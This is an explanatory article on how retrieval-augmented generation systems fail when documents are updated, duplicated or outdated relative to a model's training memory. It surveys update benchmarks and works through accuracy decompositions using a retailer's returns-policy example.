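# Reliability of retrieval-augmented generation when documents change or contradict the model

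## How a retrieval-augmented system answers, and what an update changes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds text relevant to a question in a collection of documents, and a language model writes an answer with that text in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, describe two typical systems, one that helps researchers ask questions about a set of papers and another that answers students' questions from their course material.

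Retrieval-augmented systems are appealing largely because they are easier to update. Changing what a language model has learned takes more training, whereas anyone with access can edit a document. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a question about an actor's current age. If the actor has died since the model was trained, the Wikipedia entry in the training data is out of date, and the model is more likely to answer correctly if it receives the current entry with the question. This requires that the collection contain the current entry, the search find it, and the model use it. Documents in the collection can also go out of date and cause errors.

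### From document to answer

Suppose a large retailer publishes its returns policy on the web. On 1 March 2026, the retailer extended the time customers have to return an item from 30 days to 60. A customer now asks the retailer's RAG system, "How many days do I have to return something?"

Long before the customer typed this question, software had cut every document into passages (Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into pieces of 100 words) and stored them in a searchable index. Barnett and colleagues explain that very short passages leave some questions unanswerable, while very long ones bring irrelevant text into the answer. When a document changes over time, cutting it up can also separate the sentence with the limit from the line "effective 1 March 2026", so that the model receives the limit without its date.

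The index is also a copy of the documents, so it doesn't change when an employee amends the policy on the website. Some process must still fetch the new version, split it into passages and replace the old ones.

When the question arrives, the retriever ranks the passages. Lexical retrieval, for which BM25 is the standard method, ranks them by the words they share with the question. Dense retrieval uses a separate model to turn the question and each passage into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. It can therefore match "send back" with "return", which word matching alone would miss. Many systems add a reranker, which rescores and reorders the passages from the first search.

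The usual measure of a retriever is recall at k (R@k), the share of test questions for which the right document is among the first k results. An R@5 of 0.9 means that the right document is in the top five for nine questions in ten. R@k does not account for the other results, which matters when documents have versions. A retriever that ranks three copies of the 30-day policy above the correct 60-day policy still scores a success at k = 5.

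The top few passages then go to the reader, the language model that writes the answer. If the retriever returns more text than the model can take in, a consolidation step trims it. This step can drop the right passage after the system has found it, which Barnett and colleagues list as a separate failure point.

Many current systems run these steps in a loop, an approach called agentic search. The model writes a search query, reads the results, and searches again until it judges the evidence sufficient or exhausts its budget. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as common. Because the model writes the query, it can make a mistake before any search takes place. For example, if in 2026 it adds "2025" to a query about today's policy, the retriever looks for documents from the wrong year.

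### The model's memory and its cutoff

The reader can answer many questions without documents by using the model's memory, meaning what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues contrasted it with the index, a second memory made of ordinary text that people can read and rewrite directly.

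The model's memory ends at a training cutoff, the date after which no new text entered the training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September 2026, so the model was at least two months out of date at release. Cutoffs also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. An operator who changes the reader therefore also changes the memory. The retailer's system might go from a model that learned 30 days to one that learned 60, even though no document changed.

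*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source matches. The effective cutoff can differ from one source to the next, partly because web crawls contain many old copies of pages. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model may have several partial cutoffs, perhaps one for each stage of training, and that the date a model gives when a user asks for its cutoff may match neither the developer's date nor the measured one. So a model with a June 2026 cutoff may not have learned the 60-day limit. Its training data may include years of reviews, forum posts and archived pages with the number 30, and three months of pages with the number 60.

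Developers can update the memory itself through knowledge editing or continued training, both reviewed in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024). Knowledge editing changes the parameters that produce a particular fact, but it can leave the memory inconsistent with itself. Continued training on new text is expensive and can erode what the model knew before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. RAG avoids both problems by leaving the parameters alone. The memory therefore still holds the old value after someone corrects the document, and the survey concludes that RAG systems will inevitably encounter conflicts between the memory and the documents.

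### Three situations

What can go wrong with the returns question depends on where the two limits sit.

1. The document is current (60 days) and the model's memory is old (30 days).
2. The old and new versions of the document are both in the index.
3. The document is outdated (30 days) and the model's memory is right (60 days).

People usually recommend RAG when the document is current and the model's memory is old, but the system can still fail at every step. The 60-day text may not be in the index yet. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026), a review of RAG design, lists index staleness as a frequent failure, along with missing content and poor ranking. If the text is in the index, the search may miss it, for instance because the policy uses "refund window" where the customer wrote "return". The text may rank twelfth when the reader gets only five passages. Or the reader may receive it and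 still answer from memory.

When the new text isn't retrieved, the system should abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". But Barnett and colleagues warn that a system can answer a question close to the documents' subject even when the documents don't contain the answer, and here the model already has an answer in memory. The customer sees "30 days" whichever step fails, but the remedies differ. Refreshing the index won't help if the model ignores the passages it receives, and a better prompt can't make up for a passage that was never retrieved. Operators who follow Barnett and colleagues' advice to store ready-made answers to frequent questions, which saves time and money, also need to check those answers, since a stored "30 days" can remain after the index is corrected.

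Both versions can end up in the index because someone uploads the new file and forgets to remove the old one. An organization may also keep the old text deliberately, since a customer who bought a coat in January 2026 may still be subject to the 30-day limit, and an auditor may want to know what the rule was. On the open web, nobody can delete all the old pages.

The two versions are nearly identical. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, points out that when such a policy is amended from "30 days" to "60 days", the question's embedding is almost equally close to both versions, so a retriever without information about time cannot tell them apart. Lexical retrieval has the same problem, because the customer's question contains neither number and the two texts share nearly all their other words. Small differences in wording or length then determine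 which one ranks higher. The old version may push the new one out of the top few results, or both may reach the reader, which picks the wrong one or merges them into "30 to 60 days".

Using the newest passage often works, but Hu and colleagues point out that a newer page may answer a slightly different question. If the retailer published a page in May 2026 that gives 14 days for opened electronics, a system that always uses the most recent page will tell the customer with the coat "14 days".

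Designers most easily overlook the case where the document is outdated but the model's memory is correct, because RAG is supposed to repair old knowledge. This happens when the reader is newer than the index. Suppose the job that refreshes the index stopped working in January, and the operator then installed a model that had learned the 60-day limit. The retriever returns the most relevant passage it has, the reader follows it, and the system tells the customer "30 days", although the model would have answered "60 days" without any documents. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) named this failure in the title of their paper, *Stale-Document Poisoning*. It doesn't require a forged document. One of their examples is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which overruled *Chevron* and ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. An honest legal summary from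 2020 became misleading on the day of the ruling.

Whether a statement still applies depends on its validity interval, the period during which it holds, rather than on the document's date. A policy from 2019 may still be in force, and a notice from last month may already have been replaced. The validity interval for the 30-day limit ended on 28 February 2026, regardless of when someone wrote the page or copied it into the index.

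### Conflicts with memory and conflicts between passages

The three situations involve two kinds of disagreement. Xu and colleagues call a clash between the model's memory and a passage in its input, or "context", a context-memory conflict. They call a clash between two passages an inter-context conflict. A context-memory conflict occurs when a current document contradicts an old memory, or an outdated document contradicts a correct one. Two versions in the index create an inter-context conflict, and often a context-memory conflict as well, since the model's memory will match only one of them. The survey also describes intra-memory conflict, in which a model gives different answers to different phrasings of the same question. A model trained on both limits could well do this.

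The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds leave different evidence. Passages have sources, and may have dates, version numbers or a line such as "this replaces the policy of 2024". An engineer can use these to remove or label the old version before the reader sees it. The model's memory has no such records, so no one can look up when, or from which page, the model learned "30 days". The only way to find out that it did is to ask it the question without documents.

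Updated information is the most obvious source of conflict, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names it as a prevalent cause of conflicts between the context and the model's memory. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts conflicts within the supplied text into six types, only one of which is temporal. The others are misinformation, inference, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. For example, the page on opened electronics conflicts with the general returns policy even though both are current and correct.

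### Why no fixed rule is right

A designer could try to settle this with a standing instruction to the reader. The table applies three such instructions to the returns question, where the right answer is always 60 days.

| Rule | Current document, old memory | Both versions in the index | Outdated document, correct memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the document | 60 days, right | No verdict, since the documents disagree | 30 days, wrong |
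| Always trust the model | 30 days, wrong | Right only if the memory is current | 60 days, right |
| Always trust the newest document | 60 days, right | Right if the newest document covers the same case | 30 days, wrong |

The first two rules have this problem whatever the details of the example. The reader has one number in the passage and another in memory, and the two numbers simply swap places when the document is outdated and the memory correct instead of the reverse. A rule based only on where a number came from picks the same source in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

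The two cases are arguably not equally common. If an operator refreshes the index every night, the documents will nearly always be newer than the model, so trusting them is a sensible default. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) make the same case in *Memory vs. Context?* with an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions until the 2026 final, and a model whose training ended earlier should accept a prompt that reports Spain's victory. But the default works only as well as the index is maintained. Fouilhé and colleagues also identify an exception that maintenance cannot remove. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the model's input to steer its answers, and a model that always trusts its input has no defence against this.

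In their survey, Xu and colleagues find the same tension among proposed remedies. Some methods train a model to follow its context, for cases where the model's knowledge is out of date, while others train it to resist its context, for cases where somebody has supplied false text. They consider blind faithfulness to either the context or the model's memory undesirable. An outdated returns policy doesn't fit either case neatly, because it is a genuine document but is older than the memory it contradicts.

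Ahmed and colleagues instead ask for selective trust, meaning that the reader should rely on a passage when it still applies at the time of the question. This requires information about when the statement stopped applying, or that another has replaced it. The sentence "Customers may return items within 30 days" contains neither, so the system has to get this information from somewhere else.

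## Building a test in which the answers have changed

Before fixing any of these failures, a builder needs to know which ones the system has and how often they occur. Measuring this requires a set of questions with known answers. Lists of common customer questions and public question sets such as HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia, are easy to get, but either will miss many of the failures because the model can answer so many of the questions without any documents.

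*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and two models from the Gemini and Claude families answered between 31% and 78% of the questions in existing RAG question sets without any documents. The paper calls this knowledge leakage. It gets worse as a question set ages, because developers train later models on text that includes the questions and answers.

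Leakage hides failed searches. Suppose a retriever finds the right passage for 80 of 100 questions, and the reader always answers correctly when it has that passage. If the model also knows 70 of the 100 answers from training, spread evenly over the set, it will answer 14 of the other 20 questions correctly from memory. The system scores 94, and its builder concludes that the search rarely fails, although it fails for one question in five.

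If the same system is given 100 questions whose answers have all changed since the model was trained, its score falls to 80. The retriever is no worse than before, but on the questions it misses, the model's memory can only supply old answers. The score may fall further, because the reader may stick to its memory even when it has the right passage. An ordinary test set can't reveal this second problem, because when the passage and the memory agree, nobody can tell which one the reader followed.

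The answer key also goes out of date. If the retailer wrote its test questions in February 2026, the key gives 30 days, and from 1 March a correct answer of 60 days is marked wrong. *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists such false errors among the reasons for abandoning fixed question sets.

In *Construction of a Japanese RAG Benchmark Using Synthetic Documents on Non-existent Entities*, Li, Ohagi and colleagues shut out the model's memory by using documents about invented entities and events. This cleanly tests whether a system can find and read a passage. But a model has learned nothing about an invented company's returns policy that the passage could contradict. Having a model write new questions is even less reliable. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks*, models could answer 18% to 53% of such questions without documents.

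A test of updates needs two answers to each question, an old one that the model or an old document may supply and a new one that now counts as correct. Researchers have produced such pairs by editing documents and collecting real revisions.

### Editing the documents

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) edited school textbooks to build *KNOWSHIFTQA*, a set of 3,005 multiple-choice questions on 2,205 passages in physics, chemistry, biology, geography and history. People and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shared the work.

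They broke each passage into simple facts of the form "night-vision goggles, detect, infrared light", linked these into a graph, and turned paths that matched a fixed pattern into questions. For each question, they chose a plausible but false answer and made it the correct answer. They then substituted it for the original answer throughout the passage and adjusted any other statement that no longer fitted. Human annotators checked the questions and kept 90.5%, some after small corrections. The calls to the model cost about 300 dollars in total.

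One of the original passages is about halophiles, organisms whose name means "salt-loving" and which live in very salty environments such as the Great Salt Lake in Utah and the Dead Sea. In the edited passage, the name means "pressure-loving" and the organisms live under high pressure in the Mariana Trench. The question is what type of environment halophiles typically live in, and the options are high acidity, high salt, high pressure and high sugar. The edit changes the correct answer from high salt to high pressure.

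Changing the location as well makes the whole passage consistent, so a reader that still chooses "high salt" is most likely answering from memory. If the editors had replaced only the word "salt", the passage would still have mentioned the Dead Sea, and the reader might have inferred "high salt" from the text. The old answer is still among the four options, so a tester can count it separately from other mistakes.

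Zheng and colleagues wrote five types of question. "Multi-hop" means that the answer depends on more than one fact.

| Type (number of questions) | What the reader must do | Example | Answer before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Direct (610) | Find one fact in the passage | What type of light do night-vision goggles detect? | Infrared; ultraviolet |
| Multi-hop Direct (655) | Link facts in the passage | Which scientist developed an equation for the wavelength of a particle? | Louis de Broglie; Maurice de Broglie |
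| Multi-hop Distant (708) | Link facts that stand far apart in the passage | Which pump creates the electrochemical gradient that enables secondary active transport? | Sodium-potassium pump; calcium pump |
| Multi-hop Implicit (417) | Combine an edited fact with one from memory | Who discovered the radioactive element commonly found in uranium ores? | Marie Curie; Jöns Jacob Berzelius |
| Distant Implicit (615) | Link distant facts and add one from memory | Who discovered the organelle responsible for the process that produces ATP? | Albert von Kölliker; Camillo Golgi |

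The two implicit types require the reader to combine a new fact from the passage with information from its memory. The edited passage states that thorium, instead of polonium, is the element found in uranium ores, but it doesn't name thorium's discoverer, which has to come from memory. Zheng and colleagues limited the remembered part to widely known facts, so that a wrong answer would point to a failure to combine the two sources, not a missing fact. The retailer could face the same problem if its returns page changes the warehouse from Lille to Rotterdam and a customer asks which country the parcel is going to. The page gives only the city, so the model has to supply the country, the Netherlands.

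The main advantage of editing is control. Each question has a version from before the edit and one from after it, with nearly identical passages, so a drop in accuracy between them is very probably due to the update. The builder also knows in advance that a model that learned the textbook fact will disagree with the edited passage. *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (2025) reused the set for this reason, to force systems to rely on what they retrieve.

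The drawback is that the updates are fictional, and a capable model may have good grounds for rejecting them. "Halo-" comes from the Greek word for salt, so the edited passage contradicts the organism's name as well as a fact about its habitat. When a shop extends its returns period to 60 days, by contrast, nothing else in the model's training makes the new figure absurd. Zheng and colleagues reply that the textbook is the authority in a classroom, so a model told to answer from it has failed to follow an instruction if it answers from memory, even if the refusal could be called honest. That is fair for their setting, but a poor score on edited text still combines reliance on outdated facts with sensible resistance to false ones, and it may overstate the trouble that genuine updates cause. They also warn against using the set to judge factual accuracy.

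The test is also limited because the document is always right. On the three types of question that need no outside knowledge, a reader that accepted every passage it received could get full marks, so a high score on this set is no evidence that a system can detect an outdated document.

Zheng and colleagues chose edits because real disagreements between textbooks and models are rare, noisy and hard to collect in bulk. Facts that change over time are often numbers or single attributes, which make up little of a school textbook. They make up much more of a shop's policies, a price list or a software manual, where real revisions are also easier to find.

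### Collecting real revisions

Wikipedia keeps its old versions, which makes it a convenient source of facts that have really changed. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly Wikipedia snapshots from June to November 2024. But most edits, such as fixing a comma or changing "USA" to "United States", change no facts.

They first used a diff algorithm, which finds what changed between two versions of a file, to compare each article sentence by sentence with the next month's version. Over five months, this produced about 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences. Simple rules then removed about three quarters of the pairs: pronoun changes, spelling corrections, very common substitutions, and edits that only added or only deleted text.

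That left 943,142 pairs, too many to send to a large model, so Ouyang and colleagues trained a small one, with half a billion parameters, to decide whether a pair recorded a factual change. Three annotators labelled about 2,000 pairs for this. The classifier received each pair with the deleted words struck through and the new ones underlined, and it was right for 96.8% of the test pairs. Only about a fifth of the labelled pairs were factual changes, so a classifier that rejected everything would have been right about 80% of the time. A more informative measure is the classifier's F1 score of 95.1%, which combines the share of flagged pairs that were real changes with the share of real changes that it flagged.

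The classifier passed 133,973 pairs to a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a question for each pair that the old and new sentences answer differently. For example, the July version of the article on the basketball player Russell Westbrook gave his team as the Los Angeles Clippers, and the August version gave the Denver Nuggets. The question asks which team he plays for, and the record holds both answers, both sentences and the dates of the two versions. The model then checked that the two answers differed, that the question was clear and complete on its own, and that it didn't refer to a date or an update. If a question failed, the model could try up to three more times. When people reviewed 500 of the finished questions, at least 98% passed on every point.

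The result is 96,124 questions. If a fact changes again in a later month, Ouyang and colleagues keep the question, update the correct answer and add the previous one to a list of outdated answers. Most questions have one outdated answer, but 66 have five. They also built a search engine over 219,463 documents that include both current and old versions of the articles. A tester can give the model the current passage, the outdated one or both, and can vary which comes first. KnowShiftQA doesn't offer this because it never puts the original and edited versions of a passage in the same index.

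Using real revisions also limits the test, because the outdated passages in this set are earlier versions of the same articles as the current ones and closely resemble them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated text on the web is much more varied. An old returns limit might survive in a forum post, a newspaper column or a price-comparison site, each with its own wording. A system's performance on two versions of one page is weak evidence of how well it would handle those sources. The resemblance is realistic, however, for a company's own archive of policy documents, where the index does contain near-identical versions.

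The method has other limitations. The filter discards edits that only add or delete text, so the set has no questions about rules withdrawn without replacement. A diff also can't show whether an edit reflects a change in the world or corrects a mistake, so some "outdated" answers may never have been true. Each passage has the date of its Wikipedia version, which may be weeks after the event.

Nor does a real revision guarantee a conflict with the model's memory. A model trained in 2023 would be surprised by Westbrook's move to Denver, while one trained in 2026 has probably read about it many times. Tang and colleagues deal with this by sorting facts according to a model's training cutoff. They took three snapshots of Wikipedia and of Wikidata, its companion database of structured facts. The first dates from September 2021, the second from January 2024, which stood for the cutoff of models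 then in use, and the third from May 2024, when the test took place. Comparing the snapshots gave three groups:

- Stable facts (3,819 questions) stayed the same throughout.
- Evolved facts (3,491) were already established at the first date and changed later.
- Uncharted facts (2,954) appeared only after the cutoff.

For the retailer, the address of its oldest shop is stable, the returns limit is evolved, and the terms of a repair service that opened last month are uncharted. Uncharted questions test whether the system can supply something the model never learned. Evolved questions also test whether it can override the outdated answer the model did learn. Stable questions are a control. If accuracy is low on those too, the cause is probably bad search or bad reading rather than the updates.

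To reduce errors from Wikidata, Tang and colleagues kept an evolved or uncharted fact only if the current Wikipedia page mentioned it and the previous version didn't. They restricted the set to facts about people. Four researchers checked 180 questions and rated the answers 91% to 98% accurate, depending on the group.

The groups reflect what a model should know given its reported cutoff, which isn't always what it does know. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 32% of the single-fact stable questions correctly. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, nothing in the original release is new. Tang and colleagues made the dates adjustable so that testers can repeat the comparison with newer snapshots.

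### Regenerating the questions

Some researchers publish the software that generates their questions, so that the test can be updated when its sources change. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, generated 48,322 questions from company filings, OECD economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes, and can add more when new reports appear. Their tests also alter the passages by deleting the answer or rewording the text, but never by replacing the current answer with an old one. They therefore show whether a model reports that an answer is missing, but not whether it would repeat an outdated answer from a passage.

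*DRAGOn* (Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from Russian news sites, which its software visits every day. It discards facts already in Wikidata and questions that two small models can answer without context, though a larger model may still know some of what remains. Each release has a version number, so two systems can be compared on the same questions, and the official answers stay private. If a site has edited an article several times, the collection includes only the latest version. That is sensible for a test of fresh knowledge, but it removes the conflicts between old and new text that a company with an untidy index needs to examine.

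### Removing the labels

A test with both versions in the index can still be too easy. If the old policy begins with the word "deprecated", any competent reader will avoid it, and the score does not measure how the system handles old files that nobody labelled.

In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) proposes a marker-free rule to prevent this. The old and new texts must be identical except for the changed value, and neither may contain a word such as "old", "current", "legacy" or "outdated". One test pair states that a session timeout is 1,800 seconds, then that it is 3,600 seconds. Only the order in which the two statements entered the store shows which is current.

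Yadav adopted the rule after finding the problem in an earlier test. Removing the label "[OUTDATED]" from its texts lowered the accuracy of a RAG system with a reranker by 14 points. Yadav's own system lost 4 points, and a variant without its rule for retiring old facts lost 18. The evidence is thin because Yadav develops the system that did best, the four marker-free sets have only 20 to 30 scenarios each, and all of them use short template sentences. But the effect is easy to believe, and checking for it on another collection takes little work.

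Even without a label, a model can guess which value is newer from the values themselves. One of Yadav's four sets covers software versions, such as a change from 1.24.0 to 1.26.4. When the ordinary RAG system had to answer, it chose the old value less often on this set than on the other three. Yadav attributes this to a lucky guess that the higher number is newer. The same guess could work for longer returns periods, higher prices and later years, so a test should include some changes in which the number goes down.

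Applied strictly, the rule leaves the reader to guess which value is newer, because nothing in the text indicates the order. The test then mainly measures whether the storage system keeps track of order, rather than the reader's judgement. Ouyang and colleagues instead gave the reader today's date and the last-modified date of every document. For most organisations, the useful comparison is between accuracy with dates and labels, which shows how the system performs on well-kept documents, and accuracy without them, which shows how much it depends on that upkeep.

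### A procedure for one's own documents

Someone with a collection of documents can borrow from all of these designs. A few hundred questions are enough to start. At about 80% accuracy, chance alone can move the score by roughly 8 points either way with 100 questions, and by 4 points with 400.

1. Compare successive versions of each document sentence by sentence. Discard changes of spelling, layout and wording, and have a person who knows the subject confirm that the remaining ones altered a fact. Look at deletions as well, since an old copy of a withdrawn rule may still be in the index.
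2. For each change, write a question that the two versions answer differently, without mentioning a date or an update. Record both answers, both passages, and the day on which the new answer took effect.
3. Add questions about facts that haven't changed and facts that are entirely new, and some that the documents no longer answer, where the system should abstain.
4. Put every question to the reader several times without documents. Note whether it gives the new answer, the old one or neither. Repeat this step whenever someone replaces the model.
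5. Use the notes to cover both directions. Where the model remembers 30 days, give it the current passage. Where it already knows 60, give it the outdated passage, to see whether a correct answer survives.
6. Prepare a second copy of the passages without words such as "superseded" or "new policy", and store the dates separately, so that they can be switched on and off.
7. If there are too few real changes, invent some. Alter the value everywhere it appears, along with anything that follows from it, and check the result by hand. Keep these passages in a separate index that customers can't reach, and report their scores apart from those for real changes.
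8. Give each release of the test a version number and keep its answers private. When a document changes again, move the previous answer to the list of outdated ones instead of deleting it.

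## Measuring the drop and tracing it to the retriever or the reader

The simplest way to use such a test is to compare one system's accuracy before and after the documents change. Zheng and colleagues did this with their edited textbooks and two readers from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. They paired each reader with two retrievers. One was Ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model, and the other used BM25 to rerank Ada-002's top six passages.

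| System | Accuracy before the update (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Ada-002 | 96.57 | 69.65 | 26.92 |
| GPT-4o with reranking | 97.10 | 73.71 | 23.39 |
| Llama 3 8B with Ada-002 | 87.49 | 62.60 | 24.89 |
| Llama 3 8B with reranking | 88.49 | 66.02 | 22.47 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 70%. A retailer who saw a similar drop couldn't tell from overall accuracy alone whether to pay for a better retriever or work on the reader's prompt.

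### Splitting the drop

The accuracy of any RAG system can be written as

accuracy = r × h + (1 − r) × m

where r is the share of questions for which the right passage reaches the reader, h is the reader's accuracy on those questions, and m is its accuracy on the rest. Zheng and colleagues measured the first two separately. Ada-002 ranked the right passage first for 79.23% of the questions, and the reranker did so for 84.43%. When the researchers supplied the right passage every time, GPT-4o answered 87.09% of the questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 77.77%. They did not combine these figures, but the calculation is short. The last column is what m must be to make up the difference between r × h and the measured accuracy.

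| System | r × h (%) | Measured accuracy after the update (%) | Implied accuracy on missed passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Ada-002 | 0.7923 × 87.09 = 69.0 | 69.65 | 3 |
| GPT-4o with reranking | 0.8443 × 87.09 = 73.5 | 73.71 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B with Ada-002 | 0.7923 × 77.77 = 61.6 | 62.60 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B with reranking | 0.8443 × 77.77 = 65.7 | 66.02 | 2 |

When the retriever missed the passage, the system was almost always wrong. Random guessing among the four options would get 25% of the questions right. To do this much worse, a reader must consistently choose a wrong option, most likely the original textbook answer, which the model probably remembers. This is an inference, because Zheng and colleagues don't report which wrong options the readers chose.

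Before the update, the same retrieval misses lowered accuracy very little. Even if GPT-4o answered every question correctly when Ada-002 retrieved the right passage, those questions would account for only 79.23 of its 96.57 points. The other 17.34 points must come from the 20.77% of questions for which it lacked the passage, so it got at least 83% of those right. The update reduced that share to about 3%.

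A better retriever therefore helps more after the update. Reranking added 0.5 points to GPT-4o's accuracy before the update and 4.1 points after it. For Llama 3 8B, the gain rose from 1.0 to 3.4 points. In the formula, raising r increases accuracy in proportion to h − m, the advantage of having the right passage over not having it. For GPT-4o, this advantage was at most 0.17 before the update and about 0.84 after it. An engineer who compared the two retrievers with GPT-4o on the original textbooks would have seen a difference of only half a point and might well have kept the simpler one.

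The drop can be split between the retriever and the reader in a similar way. With perfect search, GPT-4o would have scored 87.09% after the update. Of the 26.9 points it lost with Ada-002, about 17.4 are therefore due to missed passages, and the other 9.5 are due to the reader. With reranking, the two parts are 13.4 and 10.0 points. For Llama 3 8B, they are 15.2 and 9.7 with Ada-002, and 11.8 and 10.7 with reranking. Missed passages account for the larger part in all four systems, but the reader's part is about 10 points with either retriever. The split is approximate because the scores before the update already include a few errors caused by missed passages.

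When GPT-4o was the reader and had the right passage, about two thirds of its mistakes were on the two implicit question types, which make up only a third of the test. These questions draw on the model's memory as well as the passage.

### Checking the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the reader received one passage. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many it received, but their results fit one much better than five. Ada-002 had the right passage in its top five for 95.44% of questions, so with five passages GPT-4o would have scored about 83% after the update, far above the measured 69.65%.

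It also assumes that the same prompt was used throughout. The reader scores come from a prompt that told the model to find the relevant sentence before answering. Without that step, GPT-4o's accuracy with the right passage was 80.43% instead of 87.09%. If the full systems had used the plainer prompt, GPT-4o's implied accuracy on missed passages would be 29% with Ada-002 and 37% with reranking, and there would be no sign that it favoured the old answer. Zheng and colleagues describe the two-step prompt as the general approach for their experiments, so the lower figures, which assume that prompt, are probably right.

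The third assumption, that the questions the retriever misses are no harder for the reader than the others, isn't quite true. Ada-002 found the right passage for 82% of the simplest questions but only 73% of the "distant implicit" ones, which were also the hardest for both readers. Multiplying separately for each question type gives 69.3% for GPT-4o and 62.1% for Llama 3 8B. The implied accuracy when the retriever misses the right passage is then about 2% for both readers, so the conclusion still holds.

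It is harder to tell where the old answers came from. The researchers edited the passage behind each question, but other passages in the same textbook may still have stated the original fact. If the retriever returned one of those, the reader was using a document rather than its memory. The retailer could have the same problem if a delivery page still mentions the 30-day limit, and a better retriever might return that page more often.

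Someone testing their own system can avoid most of this guesswork by recording, for every question, which passages reached the reader and whether the answer was right. If the reader receives several passages, r is the share of questions for which the right passage is among them after any trimming. The tester should then rerun the same questions with the right passage supplied by hand.

*Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* ran a similar test with GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. On the edited textbooks, it gave each of three RAG systems first only the passage behind the question, about 315 words, then the 30 surrounding passages, and finally the whole textbook. All three scored high in the first two settings, and clear differences appeared with the longer textbooks. This suggests that finding the passage had become the main difficulty, at least with a prompt like this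 one, which told the model that the supplied source was correct and took priority over its training. The study has no scores for the unedited textbooks, so it can't show whether the drop itself has become smaller.

### What newer tests measure

In a more recent comparison, from October 2026, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the right documents and then added other text. With the right documents alone, it answered 70.8% of the questions correctly. Adding outdated documents lowered this to 64.6%, and adding a mixture of naturally occurring distractors lowered it to 55.6%. With two kinds of adversarial text, accuracy was 43.1% and 34.0%.

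The 6-point loss from outdated documents and GPT-4o's 27-point loss measure different things. The outdated-documents test always includes the right documents, so it excludes failed searches, which caused most of the drop on the edited textbooks. Its questions are also harder, since the model got 29% of them wrong even when given only the right documents.

An average can also combine facts that a model knows well with others it barely knows. *KARLA* (2026), which presents a method for connecting language models to a knowledge base, includes an update test that separates the two. The test replaces all the facts about each of 400 entities with those of another entity of the same type, so a person might get someone else's birthplace and employer. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the replacement. The paper reports the results in four groups, from the least to the most popular entities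 on Wikipedia. A retailer could similarly separate results for its returns limit, which thousands of web pages may have quoted, from results for a handling fee that appears only in its own terms.

### Outdated answers and abstentions

Accuracy does not distinguish between giving the old answer, giving another wrong answer, and declining to answer, but these failures have different consequences. A customer who reads "I don't know" will probably ask someone else, while one who reads an outdated 30-day return limit on day 40 may keep a coat they could have returned. The outdated-answer rate measures the first failure separately, as the share of all questions answered with the value that used to be correct.

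This rate can look low simply because the system often declines to answer. Yadav measured it twice for an ordinary RAG system with a small 7-billion-parameter reader, using the unlabelled pairs of old and new values. The first measurement allowed the system to abstain, and the second required an answer.

| What changed | Correct, abstention allowed (%) | Outdated, abstention allowed (%) | Outdated, answer required (%) |
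|---|---|---|---|
| Function names | 43 | 10 | 40 |
| Configuration values | 25 | 5 | 35 |
| Software versions | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Programming interfaces | 40 | 30 | 35 |

For function names, the system gave the right answer 43% of the time, an outdated answer 10% of the time, and neither 47% of the time. When it had to answer, the outdated rate rose to 40%. The 10% rate came mostly from declining to answer, and there is little evidence that the system could distinguish current names from outdated ones.

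A tester can see part of this without a second run by dividing the number of outdated answers by the number of questions the system answered. If every reply that matched neither value was an abstention, the outdated share was 19% for function names, 17% for configuration values, 20% for software versions and 43% for programming interfaces.

The rate with abstention allowed better reflects what users currently experience. The forced rate indicates what could happen if someone changed the prompt to require an answer. Multiple-choice tests such as the edited textbooks usually force an answer too, so they may overstate how often a system that can decline would give outdated answers.

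Ouyang and colleagues combine the outcomes into one score. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the average score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table shows this scoring for two of their readers. Each received the current passage and two others. In the first case, both others were distractors, and in the second case, one was outdated.

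| Reader and passages | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, two distractors | 92.99 | 2.76 | 4.25 | 88.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one distractor and one outdated passage | 81.13 | 4.74 | 14.13 | 67.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, two distractors | 77.18 | 18.77 | 4.05 | 73.13 |
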